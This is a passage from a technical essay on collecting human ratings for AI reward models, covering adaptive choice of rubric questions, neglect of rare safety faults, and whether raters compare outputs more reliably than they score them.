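| Tone | (0, 0.8) | 1.61 | 1.11 |

Accuracy comes first because it has the strongest connection to a hidden factor. Completeness would have been nearly as good a first question, but asking about it after accuracy mostly measures substance again. Tone is the best second question, even though it would have been the weakest first one.

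Noise can change this order. If the noise variance for tone were 4 instead of 1, asking about tone second would leave a trace of 1.36, making completeness the slightly better choice. Uncertainty sampling would instead choose tone, because the noise makes the tone score even harder to predict. Zhang and colleagues use one noise variance for all questions, so a collector with some dimensions noisier than others would have to extend the model.

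The trace also gives the hidden factors equal weight, which a reward may not. Suppose the overall reward weights accuracy and completeness at 0.45 each and tone at 0.1. After the accuracy question, a tone score would reduce the variance of the reward by only 2%, while a completeness score would reduce it by 29%, so it is worth measuring substance a second time. A collector who knows the weights should minimise the variance of the reward, and use the trace when the whole row of scores matters.

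### Fixed and adaptive orders

The formula for Λ_new does not include the score itself. A high accuracy score raises the estimate of substance and a low one lowers it, but both reduce the uncertainty by the same amount. The best order of questions is therefore the same for every output, and the collector can calculate it before anyone answers one.

This follows from assuming normally distributed scores with constant noise, which doesn't fit answers on a short scale. On such a scale, a question provides more information when its answer is hard to predict, and which questions are hard to predict depends on the earlier answers. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tried an ordered logit model, which extends the logistic curve to ordered answers such as scores from 0 to 4. They chose each question by its Fisher information at the current estimate. Everyone still got the same first question, but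 the order of later questions depended on their answers. In a survey of political opinions, for example, the question about approval of President Obama came anywhere from second to twentieth.

If the order of questions is fixed and raters always answer only the first two in the example, nobody ever scores completeness. The pilot table may contain enough information to fill in the missing scores, but the reward model gets no new examples of completeness, and the collector can't tell whether the relationship between completeness and accuracy has changed. Asking some questions at random provides new scores for every dimension.

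### How well it worked in surveys

Zhang and colleagues simulated their method on real answers to US election surveys. The 2016 data had 64,600 respondents and 38 questions. They used half of the respondents to estimate the question weights with four hidden factors. For the other half, they withheld a fifth of the answers, revealed the rest one at a time in different orders, and predicted the withheld answers.

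Active selection gave a lower average error than random order or the survey's own order in short and medium surveys. Five chosen questions predicted as well as ten random ones, and 20 random questions did little better than ten chosen ones. The advantage disappeared after about two-thirds of the questions had been asked. The ordered logit model improved the predictions further, but part of that gain appeared after the first question, which was the same under both models. That part therefore came from a better model of the answers, and Zhang and colleagues leave open how much the adaptive order added.

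A real survey of Facebook users in four countries then tested the fixed order. About 4,200 people answered 33 questions in this order, and similar numbers got a random order or one written by a survey expert. The weights came from a survey a year earlier. After one question, the fixed order had reduced the prediction error more than the other two orders for some of the remaining questions. After five questions, the other two were beginning to catch up.

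More people quit the survey when the questions came in the active order. Three of the first four questions in that order were among the five that respondents skipped most often, possibly because they were controversial. The expert order lost the fewest people in the first half.

Paid raters are less likely to walk away, but informative questions may take them longer to answer. Herde and colleagues list equal cost per question among the assumptions that limit traditional active learning in practice. An easy correction is to divide each question's expected benefit by the time it takes. In the worked example, asking about accuracy reduces the trace by 0.50 and asking about completeness reduces it by 0.45. If a rater spends 90 seconds reading, then 300 seconds checking accuracy or 15 seconds judging completeness, the completeness question reduces the trace more than three times as much per second.

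Reading time again limits how much time active selection saves. If two chosen dimensions were as good as four random ones, the time per output in the running example would fall by 20%, from 150 seconds to 120. If each judgement took 300 seconds, it would fall by 47%. Active selection also has fewer dimensions to choose from in a rubric of five than in a questionnaire of 38.

### Rubric Response Theory

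Educational tests have long used adaptive questions. In a computerised adaptive test, someone who answers correctly tends to get a harder question next, because another easy one would reveal little. Zhang and colleagues cite a study in which this approach shortened a test of political knowledge by 40% while keeping its accuracy.

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, apply the idea to AI outputs. In their method, Rubric Response Theory, an output takes the place of the student and a criterion takes the place of the test question. Each prompt has its own rubric, and an AI judge decides whether an output passes each criterion. The usual reward is the share of available points that an output earns. Yazdani and colleagues instead estimate a single quality z for each output, with

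P(pass) = Φ(a(z − b))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve like the logistic one. The difficulty b is the quality at which an output passes half the time. The discrimination a determines how sharply the chance of passing rises around that point. A criterion that weak and strong outputs pass almost equally often has a discrimination near zero.

Writing P for the chance of passing and φ for the normal density, the Fisher information about z is

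I(z) = a² × φ(a(z − b))² / (P(1 − P))

It reaches its maximum of 0.64a² when z equals b and falls towards zero when the criterion is much too easy or much too hard for the output.

The method is for training in which a language model produces several outputs for one prompt and learns from how they compare. All these outputs share a rubric, so the procedure picks one criterion at a time for the whole group. It adds up each criterion's information over all outputs, has the judge apply the criterion with the highest total, re-estimates the qualities and repeats. Here is an example with one weak output (z = −1) and one strong one (z = 1):

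| Criterion | Difficulty | Discrimination | Information, weak output | Information, strong output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 0.00 | 2.55 | 2.55 |
| D | −3 | 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The judge applies criterion C first, even though the result provides almost no information about the weak output. Criterion D discriminates as sharply as C, so choosing by discrimination alone would rate them equally, but both outputs are almost certain to pass D.

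A new rubric has no record of passes and failures, so Yazdani and colleagues trained a small network to predict a and b from the text of the prompt and the criterion. Its predictions are rough, with a rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty of 0.38 to 0.48 on their four datasets, two of which covered medicine and general science.

### How much selection saved

Yazdani and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model, using eight outputs per prompt and GPT-5.5 as the judge. The table shows the percentage of criteria that the model's outputs satisfied, averaged over the four datasets.

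| Reward | Criteria judged in training | Criteria satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 71.0% |
| Rubric points | All | 73.4% |
| Rubric points | Random half | 71.1% |
| Estimated quality | All | 74.6% |
| Estimated quality | Random half | 73.0% |
| Estimated quality | Half, chosen by information | about 73.4% |

The paper's main result is that judging half the criteria gave a score within 0.1 points of the 73.4% from judging all of them with rubric points. Judging all the criteria with the new reward gave 74.6%, so leaving out half of them lowered the score by about 1.2 points.

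The comparison with a random half of the criteria is more relevant to choosing questions. Training on a random half with rubric points produced almost no improvement. Replacing the rubric points with estimated quality improved the result by 1.9 points, and choosing the criteria by information instead of at random added only about 0.4 more. On a second measure, which weights the criteria by their rubric points, choosing by information added 0.7.

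A separate test measured how closely partial judging reproduced the training signal from the full rubric. That signal is an output's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The question was how many criteria the judge could skip while keeping a correlation of 95.0% with the advantages from full judging. For outputs from trained models, the averages were:

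| Selection | Criteria left unjudged |
|---|---|
| Random | 10.0% |
| By discrimination alone | 13.0% |
| By information, in a fixed order | 19.3% |
| By information, adapting to the answers | 21.0% |

Choosing the next dimension by information roughly doubled the saving, and nearly all of the gain came from a good fixed order. For outputs from models before training, the fixed order did slightly better than the adaptive one. A collector who used a fixed order to avoid changing the form after every answer would therefore have lost little here.

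Much of the saving was possible because most criteria didn't distinguish between outputs. Depending on the dataset and model, 52% to 81% of criteria got the same verdict for all eight outputs in a group.

Yazdani and colleagues ran each training condition once, and their confidence intervals cover variation between prompts but not between training runs, so a difference of 0.4 points could be luck. With full judging, the new reward also did no better on average than rubric points for two other base models, scoring 0.2 points lower with one and 0.1 points higher with the other.

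An AI judge can also be more consistent than a human rater. When GPT-5.5 judged the same question repeatedly, its verdicts differed from its majority verdict only 1.27% of the time, far less often than people changed their minds in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. With noisier answers, the collector has to ask more questions, and the estimates of difficulty and discrimination become less reliable.

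Finally, the model assumes that a single quality explains an output's results on every criterion. If an output is accurate but rude, its failures on tone will lower the estimate of that quality, and with it the model's prediction of accuracy. The shared quality explained 73% to 85% of the dependence between pairs of criteria, and most of the excess dependence was between criteria with similar wording. Yazdani and colleagues suggest using several qualities for rubrics with explicit trade-offs, which would make their method more like Active Matrix Factorization.

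Another way to save is to have an AI judge assess every criterion in one request. In *MatrixReward* (2026), which trains on criterion-by-criterion comparisons of outputs, this cut the amount of text the judge used by 74% and lowered the average benchmark score by 0.79 points.

### Choosing by relevance

In *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) use only the criteria that apply to each prompt. They grouped criteria that doctors had written for individual medical conversations and condensed them into 29 general ones. For each new conversation, an AI selector rates every criterion's relevance from 1 to 5, and those above a fixed threshold form the rubric. On average, 11.5 of the 29 remain. For example, the criterion covering the headings of a standard clinical note is relevant only if the user wants such a note.

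The selector agreed with the human choice of criteria 83% of the time, and this figure varied little with the AI model or the wording of the instructions. Yang and colleagues also tested the selected criteria against all 29 on a set of medical tasks. A model with eight billion parameters scored 0.345 with the selected criteria and 0.051 with all 29, while a model with 32 billion scored 0.416 and 0.279. Doctors had written separate evaluation criteria for each conversation.

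These large gains don't show that relevance is a better basis for choosing what to ask a rater, because the criteria served both as the reward and as instructions in the model's prompt. Without selection, the model had to follow 29 instructions, many of them irrelevant to the task. GPT-5, which received the criteria only as instructions, also improved, from 0.486 to 0.597. Some of the trained models' gains may likewise have come from clearer prompts.

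A sensible order is to remove the dimensions that are irrelevant to the prompt first, and then choose among the rest by how much information a rating would add. An irrelevant dimension has a weight of zero, so nobody needs to fill in its score, even if a rater's answer would be informative. A relevant dimension that the collector skips still counts towards the reward, so the model has to predict its score. Correct spelling, for example, may be relevant to every prompt and yet so predictable that asking about it is a waste of time.

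### Rare but serious faults

Rules that favour informative questions tend to neglect rare faults. If 1% of outputs contain dangerous advice, the answer to "Does this output contain dangerous advice?" has an entropy of only 0.08 bits. Under Rubric Response Theory, a criterion that an output has a 99% chance of passing provides about a ninth as much information as an equally sharp criterion that it has a 50% chance of passing.

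At a pass rate of 99%, a failure would be strong evidence, pulling the estimated quality down 99 times as hard as a pass pulls it up. But the procedure has to choose the question before knowing the answer, and 99 times out of 100 the answer will be a pass. The formula measures what a verdict reveals about quality and doesn't take into account how many points a criterion carries, so a safety criterion worth ten points gets no priority over a formatting criterion worth one.

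The neglect can also sustain itself, because a model trained on no examples of dangerous answers will predict that there are none, which makes the question seem even less worth asking. Low rank makes this worse if the fault is unrelated to the other dimensions, because the fault then has almost no weight on the hidden factors. Zhang and colleagues cite rare classes as a known difficulty for active learning. They also advise survey researchers to keep any important question that the other questions predict poorly, wherever active learning places it in the order.

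Accounting for how bad it is to miss each fault changes the ranking. If the collector considers missing a dangerous answer 100 times as bad as missing a rude one, a 1% chance of danger matters twice as much as a 50% chance of rudeness. Someone has to decide how bad each fault is, because rating data can't determine that.

Relevance helps more here, because a question about harm can be relevant to every medical conversation even if the answer is rarely yes. One of Yang and colleagues' 29 criteria is about unsafe advice. However, all selected criteria counted equally in their training reward, so harmful advice lowered the reward no more than a missing heading did. They list this as a limitation.

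The simplest protection is to ask about serious faults on a fixed share of outputs, regardless of what the selection rule chooses. If 1% of outputs have a fault, 300 randomly chosen outputs have a 95% chance of including at least one case. Reading those outputs separately for this question would take nearly nine of the 100 hours, while adding it to forms that raters are already filling in would take 75 minutes. The expected three cases are enough to show that a problem exists but far too few to train a reward model to recognise it, so the collector would then have to look for more.

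### What is missing from the evidence

No published study appears to have compared active with random selection of dimensions when people rate AI outputs. The Facebook experiment used human participants, but they answered questions about themselves. Yazdani and colleagues studied AI outputs but used an AI judge. Liu and colleagues' review of active learning for human feedback describes methods for choosing comparisons, conversations and raters.

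Choosing dimensions actively may not work better than choosing them at random. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested active methods on a related problem, choosing which pairs to compare. With crowdsourced human answers on control tasks, none of the methods did better than its random version. The paper suggests that the crowdworkers may have had conflicting preferences, which the methods weren't built to handle.

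A collector can run a small test before committing to a method. Having raters score 200 outputs on all five dimensions takes about nine hours in the running example. The collector can estimate the weights from half of these outputs. On the other half, the collector hides the scores, reveals them in active, fixed or random order, and measures how well the revealed scores predict the hidden ones under each order. If random order does about as well as the others after two or three questions, the collector doesn't need a more complicated method.

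## Whether people compare better than they score

Raters can either score each output or compare two. The usual argument for comparisons is that people have no stable inner scale for quality. A 3 from one rater may mean the same as a 4 from another, or as a 4 from the same rater a week later. In a comparison, raters judge the two outputs against each other, so their answers should vary less between raters and over time.

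Any of these steps could be wrong. Raters may already have a good enough scale, or a few example answers may give them the reference point more cheaply than a second output does. Raters who want different things from an answer will disagree whether they score or compare.

### Judging one thing at a time

*The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) reviews experiments in which people identified one stimulus at a time from a known set. As the set grew, the amount of information their answers carried about the stimulus rose and then levelled off. For tones of different pitch, the limit was about 2.5 bits per judgement, equivalent to identifying between five and six tones (2^2.5) without error.

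This suggests that raters gain little from very fine scales. Wolfert and Kucherenko (2021), in *To Rate or Not To Rate*, cite similar evidence from an experiment with personality questionnaires that randomly gave people between two and eleven answer options. More than six options generally didn't make the results more precise, while four or fewer often made them less precise.

A limit on scoring doesn't make comparing better, because a comparison with two possible answers carries at most one bit, while a score on a five-point scale can carry up to 2.3 bits. Miller also declined to link his limit to the popularity of seven-point rating scales, and suspected that the number seven kept recurring by coincidence.

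Later psychologists argued that even these "absolute" judgements are relative. Donald Laming proposed that people judge each stimulus against the one before it. In 2005, Neil Stewart, Gordon Brown and Nick Chater published a model in which people keep no lasting memory of magnitudes. In their model, a listener estimates the difference between a tone and the previous one, then adds it to the previous tone's correct label, which the experimenter has announced. The model reproduces the limit on accuracy and how each answer depends on the stimulus before it.

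If raters work like this, an output's score depends partly on what they read just before it. Showing outputs in random order turns this effect into noise but doesn't remove it. In a comparison, the collector at least chooses and records the reference. But tones are an extreme case, because they differ in only one way and listeners have no other method of judging them. A rater checking accuracy can count the errors in an answer without remembering the previous one.

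### What a second output adds

Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, proposed a model of comparisons in 1927. Each time a person looks at an item, it makes an impression on them, and the strength of that impression varies from one occasion to the next. The person picks whichever item makes the stronger impression. If the average impressions are S₁ and S₂, with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation r, then

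P(1 beats 2) = Φ((S₁ − S₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂))

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. Using a logistic curve instead, with the same amount of noise for every pair, gives the Bradley-Terry model.

The benefit of seeing both items together depends on r. A person in a generous mood overrates both items, which makes r positive, and much of the error cancels. But Thurstone also described the opposite effect, in which one unusually fine piece of handwriting makes the other look worse. This contrast makes r negative and adds to the noise. Suppose two outputs differ by 1 and each impression has a standard deviation of 1:

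| Correlation r | Standard deviation of the difference | Chance of picking the better output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 84% |
| 0 | 1.41 | 76% |
| −0.5 | 1.73 | 72% |

When r is zero, a comparison is exactly as noisy as the difference between two independent scores based on the same impressions. Thurstone considered zero a safe assumption for complex items such as handwriting and children's drawings. His model therefore doesn't imply that people compare better than they score. He designed it to build a scale from comparisons and didn't test comparisons against scores.

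When one rater scores two outputs in the same sitting, as in HelpSteer2, subtracting one score from the other removes the rater's general leniency, as a comparison does. Comparisons have a clearer advantage over scores from different people or different days. Raters who compare also don't have to convert an impression into a number, which people may do differently even when their impressions are the same.

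Example answers can provide some of this benefit with less reading, because a rater reads them only once, while each comparison requires reading a second output. Wolfert and Kucherenko recommend labelling every point on a scale and showing raters poor and excellent examples before they start.

### Experiments with both formats

Wolfert and Kucherenko tested comparisons and scores on videos of an animated speaker whose gestures came from three machine-learning models. They recruited 130 people online and kept the 100 who passed attention checks. Each person judged ten pairs of videos in both formats, with the order of the formats assigned at random. They compared each pair by choosing the video with the more human-like movements or answering "equal", and scored it by rating each video from 1 to 5.

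The comparisons were more reliable than the scores. The average of 12 people's answers had a reliability of 0.77 for comparisons and 0.62 for scores, where 1 would mean that different groups of raters always gave the same result. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.06 to 0.27. By the standard formula for averaging more raters, about 25 people would have to score the videos to match the reliability of 12 people comparing them. Individual raters agreed poorly in both formats, with a weighted kappa of 0.23 for comparisons and 0.14 for scores.

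Participants took 25 seconds to compare a page of two videos and 31 seconds to score it. However, they could play both videos at once only in the comparison format, which may explain some of the difference. Both formats showed that the quality gap was larger for one pair of models than for the other. Of the participants, 56% preferred comparisons, which is statistically indistinguishable from half.

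In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (Minni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight people judged how well captions described images. They scored ten captions from 1 to 5, and compared ten pairs of captions for different images and ten pairs for the same image. To measure agreement the same way across tasks, the researchers turned each person's scores into comparisons, leaving out pairs with equal scores.

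| Task | Average kappa between raters | Average gap in quality within pairs | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores, turned into comparisons | 0.69 | about 1.4 | 10.16 |
| Comparisons, different images | 0.85 | 2.57 | 9.45 |
| Comparisons, same image | 0.78 | 1.16 | 9.52 |

The gap in quality comes from earlier ratings of the same captions on a scale of 1 to 5. When the images were different, the captions in each pair differed so much in quality that seven of the eight people gave identical answers to all ten questions. Minni and colleagues acknowledge that this made the task easy. The same-image comparisons are better evidence, because raters agreed more than they did when scoring, even though the captions were slightly closer in quality. But with eight people and ten pairs, the advantage could easily be due to the choice of captions.

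The time saving is even less certain. Only five of the eight people were faster at comparing captions for different images than at scoring, and only four were faster when the captions were for the same image. One slow scorer accounts for most of the difference in averages. Without that person, scoring averaged 9.0 seconds and the two kinds of comparison averaged 8.9 and 9.1. But one comparison covers two captions, and scoring both to put them in order would take about 20 seconds.

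Minni and colleagues also trained one model on 9,988 scores and another on 9,988 comparisons. The two models ranked new captions almost equally well, with Kendall rank correlations of 0.811 and 0.800. But the researchers had generated the comparisons from average scores that people had given earlier, so the result has no bearing on whether people are better at comparing than scoring. It does show that a model can learn a good ranking from the winners alone.

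In *Leveraging Human Feedback to Scale Educational Datasets Combining Crowdworkers and Comparative Judgement* (Henkel and Hills, 2023), about 40 crowdworkers graded answers to reading comprehension questions. One group decided whether a single answer was correct. The other saw a correct and an incorrect answer and chose the more correct one. Accuracy was 73% for single answers and 86% for pairs. Agreement between workers, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.66 for single answers and 0.80 for pairs.

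Much of that gain in accuracy would occur even if people judged each answer equally well in both formats. Suppose correct answers seem more correct than incorrect ones by 1.23 standard deviations on average. A person who calls an answer correct when it seems better than the midpoint between the two averages will be right 73% of the time. The same person, given one answer of each kind, will be right 81% of the time by picking the one that seems more correct. The remaining five percentage points need another explanation, such as people judging better when they can see both answers.

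Henkel and Hills also had about 250 crowdworkers judge how expressively and naturally students read stories aloud in 44 recordings. Alpha was 0.70 when people put each recording into one of two categories and 0.78 when they compared two recordings. Two categories are a very coarse scale, so neither experiment shows how comparisons would do against scores from 1 to 5. Assignment to the formats was also not fully random.

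*The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) describes a 2007 study in which people took longer and agreed less when they scored machine translations than when they ranked them. WMT, the annual machine translation competition, used rankings until 2016. In 2017 it adopted scores from 0 to 100. In a trial, these scores had ordered the systems in much the same way as rankings, and they also measured how good each system was.

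There is less evidence about stability over time. Wolfert and Kucherenko cite a study in which people's choices of the most and least attractive faces in a set were more repeatable than ratings. The three-day test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* covered only comparisons, so it can't show whether scores would have been more or less repeatable.

Comparisons have saved a lot of time in tasks where people can take in an item at a glance. In one study cited by Wolfert and Kucherenko, people who judged physical strength from photographs were 67% faster with comparisons. Minni and colleagues cite a study of paintings in which a score took 27 seconds and a comparison took 10. Comparisons can save less time on long text. In the running example, comparing two outputs on one dimension takes 2 × 90 + 15 = 195 seconds and scoring both takes 210, a saving of 7%. Even if the comparison itself took no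 time, the saving would be only 14%.

### Agreement and accuracy

Most of these experiments measured agreement, but raters can agree and still be wrong. If they all mistake a confident tone for accuracy, their comparisons of accuracy will be highly consistent but often wrong.

The single-answer grades in Henkel and Hills's experiment seem to include shared mistakes. If people were right 73% of the time and made their mistakes independently, two people would agree on 0.73² + 0.27² = 61% of answers. With equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, alpha would be only about 0.2. The actual alpha of 0.66 implies that people made many of their mistakes on the same answers, so asking more people wouldn't correct them.

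Measuring accuracy directly requires questions with known answers, such as the areas of circles in the Mechanical Turk experiments by Shah and colleagues.

Agreement figures for different formats may also measure different things. If one rater always gives a point more than another, the two never give the same score but always rank outputs in the same order. The reliability figures in the gesture study count this difference in leniency as disagreement for scores, while comparisons remove it. This is an advantage of comparisons if the collector would otherwise average scores from different people, but not if each rater scores both outputs and the collector uses only the difference.

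Agreement also depends on which pairs are compared. In Thurstone's model, with r at zero and a standard deviation of 1, two raters agree 64% of the time on outputs that differ by 1 and 97% of the time on outputs that differ by 3. A collector could therefore raise agreement just by picking easier pairs, without improving anyone's judgement. Since easy pairs provide little information, high agreement can be a sign that the collector is wasting questions.

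A fairer test would use the same outputs for both formats. The collector could randomly split raters into two groups and have both judge the same 30 pairs on one dimension. One group would choose the better output in each pair, and the other would score both outputs. The collector would then convert the scores into winners, breaking ties at random, and check both groups' answers against careful expert judgements. In the running example, this would take each rater less than two hours.

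### How averaged scores can misstate preferences

Averaging scores can also reverse a preference. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky show that this can happen even with a single rater who sees the points on a scale as equally spaced. Suppose a rater judges quality on a continuous scale from 0 to 5 and rounds up to a whole-number score. System X always produces outputs of quality 2.9. Half of system Y's outputs have quality 2.1 and half have quality 3.1. X has the higher average quality (2.9 against 2.6) but the lower average score (3 against 3.5).

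Such a reversal can only happen when the systems' average qualities differ by less than one point, but developers often compare systems this close. A finer scale reduces the problem, and Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend a continuous one.

Averaging scores across raters causes a further problem, because people use different parts of the scale. Suppose two raters each give X five points more than Y out of 100, and a third gives Y 40 points more than X. Y's average is then 10 points higher, even though two of the three raters prefer X. The third rater may care more, or may just spread their scores out more. Comparisons avoid this by giving each rater one vote, but they discard any real difference in how strongly people feel.

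Ethayarajh and Jurafsky cite a proof that raters' scores are comparable if everyone agrees on the best and worst possible outputs and gives them the same scores. For translation, a collector can come close to this by showing raters a correct and an incorrect example. This doesn't work for stories or open-ended advice, because an output can be excellent in too many different ways.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky tested averaged scores on stories written by four sizes of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and by human writers. Each of 90 crowdworkers read five stories from each source. The workers scored individual stories from 1 to 5 and estimated the chance that one source was a better writer than another. Based on earlier research, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky expected each larger model to beat the next smaller one, human writers to beat the smallest model, and human writers and the largest model to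 be about equal.

The estimates matched all five expectations and the average scores matched two. In two other comparisons, the scores favoured the larger model, but the differences weren't statistically significant. The scores also put human writers 0.39 points below the largest model, where the expected difference was zero. The expectations are uncertain, since these workers may really have preferred the model's stories.

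The successful question in the experiment was about whole systems, so the result doesn't show that comparing individual outputs would have worked better. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also criticise comparisons of outputs. A system may win more than half of its comparisons and still be the worse choice if it occasionally fails badly. A reward model has to judge individual outputs, so a question about whole systems can't replace scoring or comparing outputs.

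### Preferences that reverse side by side

People's preference between two options can reverse when they see each option alone instead of both together. In a 1996 experiment, the psychologist Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay for a used music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered $27 for the larger dictionary and $19 for the smaller. Among people who saw only one, the average offers were $20 for the larger and $24 for the smaller.

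Hsee's explanation was that few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot until they see another dictionary, whereas a torn cover looks bad on its own. The same could happen with AI outputs. A rater who sees a single medical answer may not notice that it leaves out a side effect but will notice a spelling mistake. A second answer that lists the side effect makes the omission obvious.

People usually see one answer at a time, so scoring answers separately may predict their satisfaction better than comparing them. But comparison is better when one answer leaves out a drug's side effect, because the other answer can reveal the omission, which can harm a user who never learns of it. Comparison is worse when it draws attention to a difference that doesn't affect the user, such as a slightly warmer greeting.

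*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested how easily such differences distract AI judges. A language model rewrote the losing answer from each pair in a set of conversations to be more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, without changing the facts. When four AI judges evaluated the pairs again, their preference flipped in about 35% of cases when they compared the answers directly, but in only 9% when they scored each answer separately.

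Comparing also led judges to report differences where there were none. Tripathi and colleagues gave the judges pairs of answers that both followed every formatting instruction and asked them to assess only how well the answers followed those instructions. The judges were allowed to declare ties but did so in only 2% to 7% of comparisons. When they scored the answers instead, they gave both the same score 85% to 93% of the time.

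The judges' scores may have resisted distraction only because they rarely change. A further test makes this less likely. It paired an answer that followed all the instructions with one that broke between one and three of them. Making the worse answer more assertive made the judges much less accurate at comparing the two, especially when that answer broke only one or two instructions. But their scores still usually put the better answer first.

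All the judges in these tests were AI models. Tripathi and colleagues cite earlier work in which people also favoured assertive answers, but whether people are more easily distracted when they compare than when they score remains to be tested. This is plausible, because a rater who has to pick a winner between two answers that are equally good on the dimension in question must decide on some other basis. An "equal" option would let people avoid this, though the AI judges rarely used theirs.

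### Two bad outputs

An output can clearly win a comparison and still be poor if the other output is worse. Wolfert and Kucherenko warn against concluding from comparisons that the winner is good. Comparisons determine only the differences between rewards, so no number of them can show how high a reward must be for an output to be acceptable.

This matters more for deciding whether to show a user any of the outputs than for choosing the best of them. A collector can follow each comparison with the question "Is the better output acceptable?" Since the rater has already read both outputs, this adds only about 15 seconds to the 195 in the running example. Raters will have different standards for what is acceptable, which reintroduces some of the problems with scores, but the collector can ask the question about only some of the pairs.

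### Pairs that differ in several ways

Thurstone began by requiring the experimenter to specify which quality people should judge. An overall comparison of two AI outputs often doesn't specify one. If one output is more accurate and the other is more tactful, raters who weight those qualities differently may pick different winners, and having a second output to compare against doesn't resolve that disagreement. Thurstone also warned that it is unsafe to pool the judgements of a group that is split over particular elements of what it is judging.

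A rater who is asked which output is more accurate doesn't have to weigh accuracy against tact. In the running example, comparing two outputs on all five dimensions takes 2 × 90 + 5 × 15 = 255 seconds, only 60 more than comparing them on one, because the rater has already read both. The extra answers are most useful when the dimensions conflict, since an overall comparison is enough when one output is better in every respect.

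Asking about one quality doesn't always stop other qualities from affecting the answer. In the study by Tripathi and colleagues, an assertive tone swayed AI judges even though they were told to assess only formatting. The halo effect may sway human raters in a similar way. A collector can check for this by including some pairs of outputs that state the same facts in different tones, and asking which is more accurate, with "equal" as an option. If raters keep choosing the more confident output, their accuracy comparisons are partly measuring confidence.

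## When a comparison is worth more than two scores

A collector can turn two scores into a comparison by declaring the output with the higher score the winner, but can't recover the scores from a comparison, which provides at most one bit. Two scores would therefore always be at least as good if people compared outputs by privately scoring each one and reporting which score was higher. The experiments in the previous section suggest that people often don't do this, and that comparisons can be less noisy. To be worth more than two scores, a comparison must be less noisy by enough to make up for the information it leaves out.

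### The break-even point for one pair

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a comparison has Fisher information p(1 − p) about the difference in rewards. Suppose a rater instead scores both outputs, and each score equals the output's reward plus independent noise with variance s². The difference between the scores has variance 2s², so its Fisher information is 1/(2s²). The comparison is worth more when p(1 − p) is greater than 1/(2s²), which means

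s > 1/√(2p(1 − p))

For a comparison to be worth more than two scores, s has to be above 1.41 if the outputs are evenly matched and above 2.36 if one wins 90% of the time. The threshold is higher for lopsided pairs because the winner is nearly certain beforehand, but scores still give information about the unknown size of the gap.

These thresholds are in units of the Bradley-Terry reward, where an output with a reward 1 higher has a 73% chance of winning. To apply them, a collector has to convert points on the scoring scale into these units. If an output whose long-run average score is one point higher wins 73% of comparisons, one point equals one unit, and an even comparison is worth more than two scores when the scores' standard deviation is above 1.41 points. If that output wins 88% of comparisons, one point equals two units and the threshold is 0.71 points.

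If the two formats take different amounts of time, the collector should compare the information per second, which multiplies the threshold by √(time to compare / time to score both):

| Chance that one output wins | Equal times | Running example (195 s and 210 s) | Comparing takes half as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.41 | 1.36 | 1.00 |
| 70% | 1.54 | 1.49 | 1.09 |
| 90% | 2.36 | 2.27 | 1.67 |
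| 95% | 3.24 | 3.13 | 2.29 |

The value of s also depends on who gives the scores. Suppose raters' leniency varies with a standard deviation of 1, and their remaining noise has a standard deviation of 1.2. If different people score the two outputs, s is √(1 + 1.44) = 1.56, and an even comparison is worth more than both scores. If one person scores both, that person's leniency cancels out, s is effectively 1.2, and the two scores are worth more than the comparison.

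### More than two outputs

The calculation for one pair flatters comparisons. A score helps to place an output relative to every other output, while a comparison measures it against one output whose own reward is uncertain. If raters compare every pair among d evenly matched outputs equally often, and the alternative is two scores for each comparison, comparisons are better only when

s > 2√((d − 1)/d)

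This threshold for s is 1.41 for two outputs, 1.90 for ten, and close to 2 for large numbers of outputs. In the earlier example with 240 comparisons among 16 outputs, the best design gave a standard error of 0.50 for the difference between any two outputs. With 480 scores, each output would get 30, and the standard error would be 0.26s. The scores would be more precise unless s was above 1.94.

### Seven tasks on Mechanical Turk

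Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, measured the noise in both formats on seven tasks. For each task, they randomly assigned 100 crowdworkers either to give numbers or choose the larger of two items. The workers rated advertising taglines, estimated the areas of circles, counted spelling mistakes in paragraphs, guessed people's ages from photographs, estimated distances between American cities, judged the frequencies of piano notes and rated image search results for relevance.

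To measure the formats the same way, the researchers converted the numbers into comparisons of consecutive items and counted a tie as half an error. The taglines and search results had no correct answers, so for those two tasks the table shows how often workers disagreed. The times are medians for the whole task.

| Task | Error, comparisons | Error, scores | Time, comparisons | Time, scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
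| Taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Spelling | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparisons had fewer errors and took less time than scores in all seven tasks. If workers compared items by privately scoring each one, their comparisons should have been no more accurate than the converted scores. Speed can be misleading, though. In the spelling task, workers who compared paragraphs took about a quarter as long as those who scored them but were wrong 40% of the time, not much better than guessing, so many of them probably weren't counting the mistakes.

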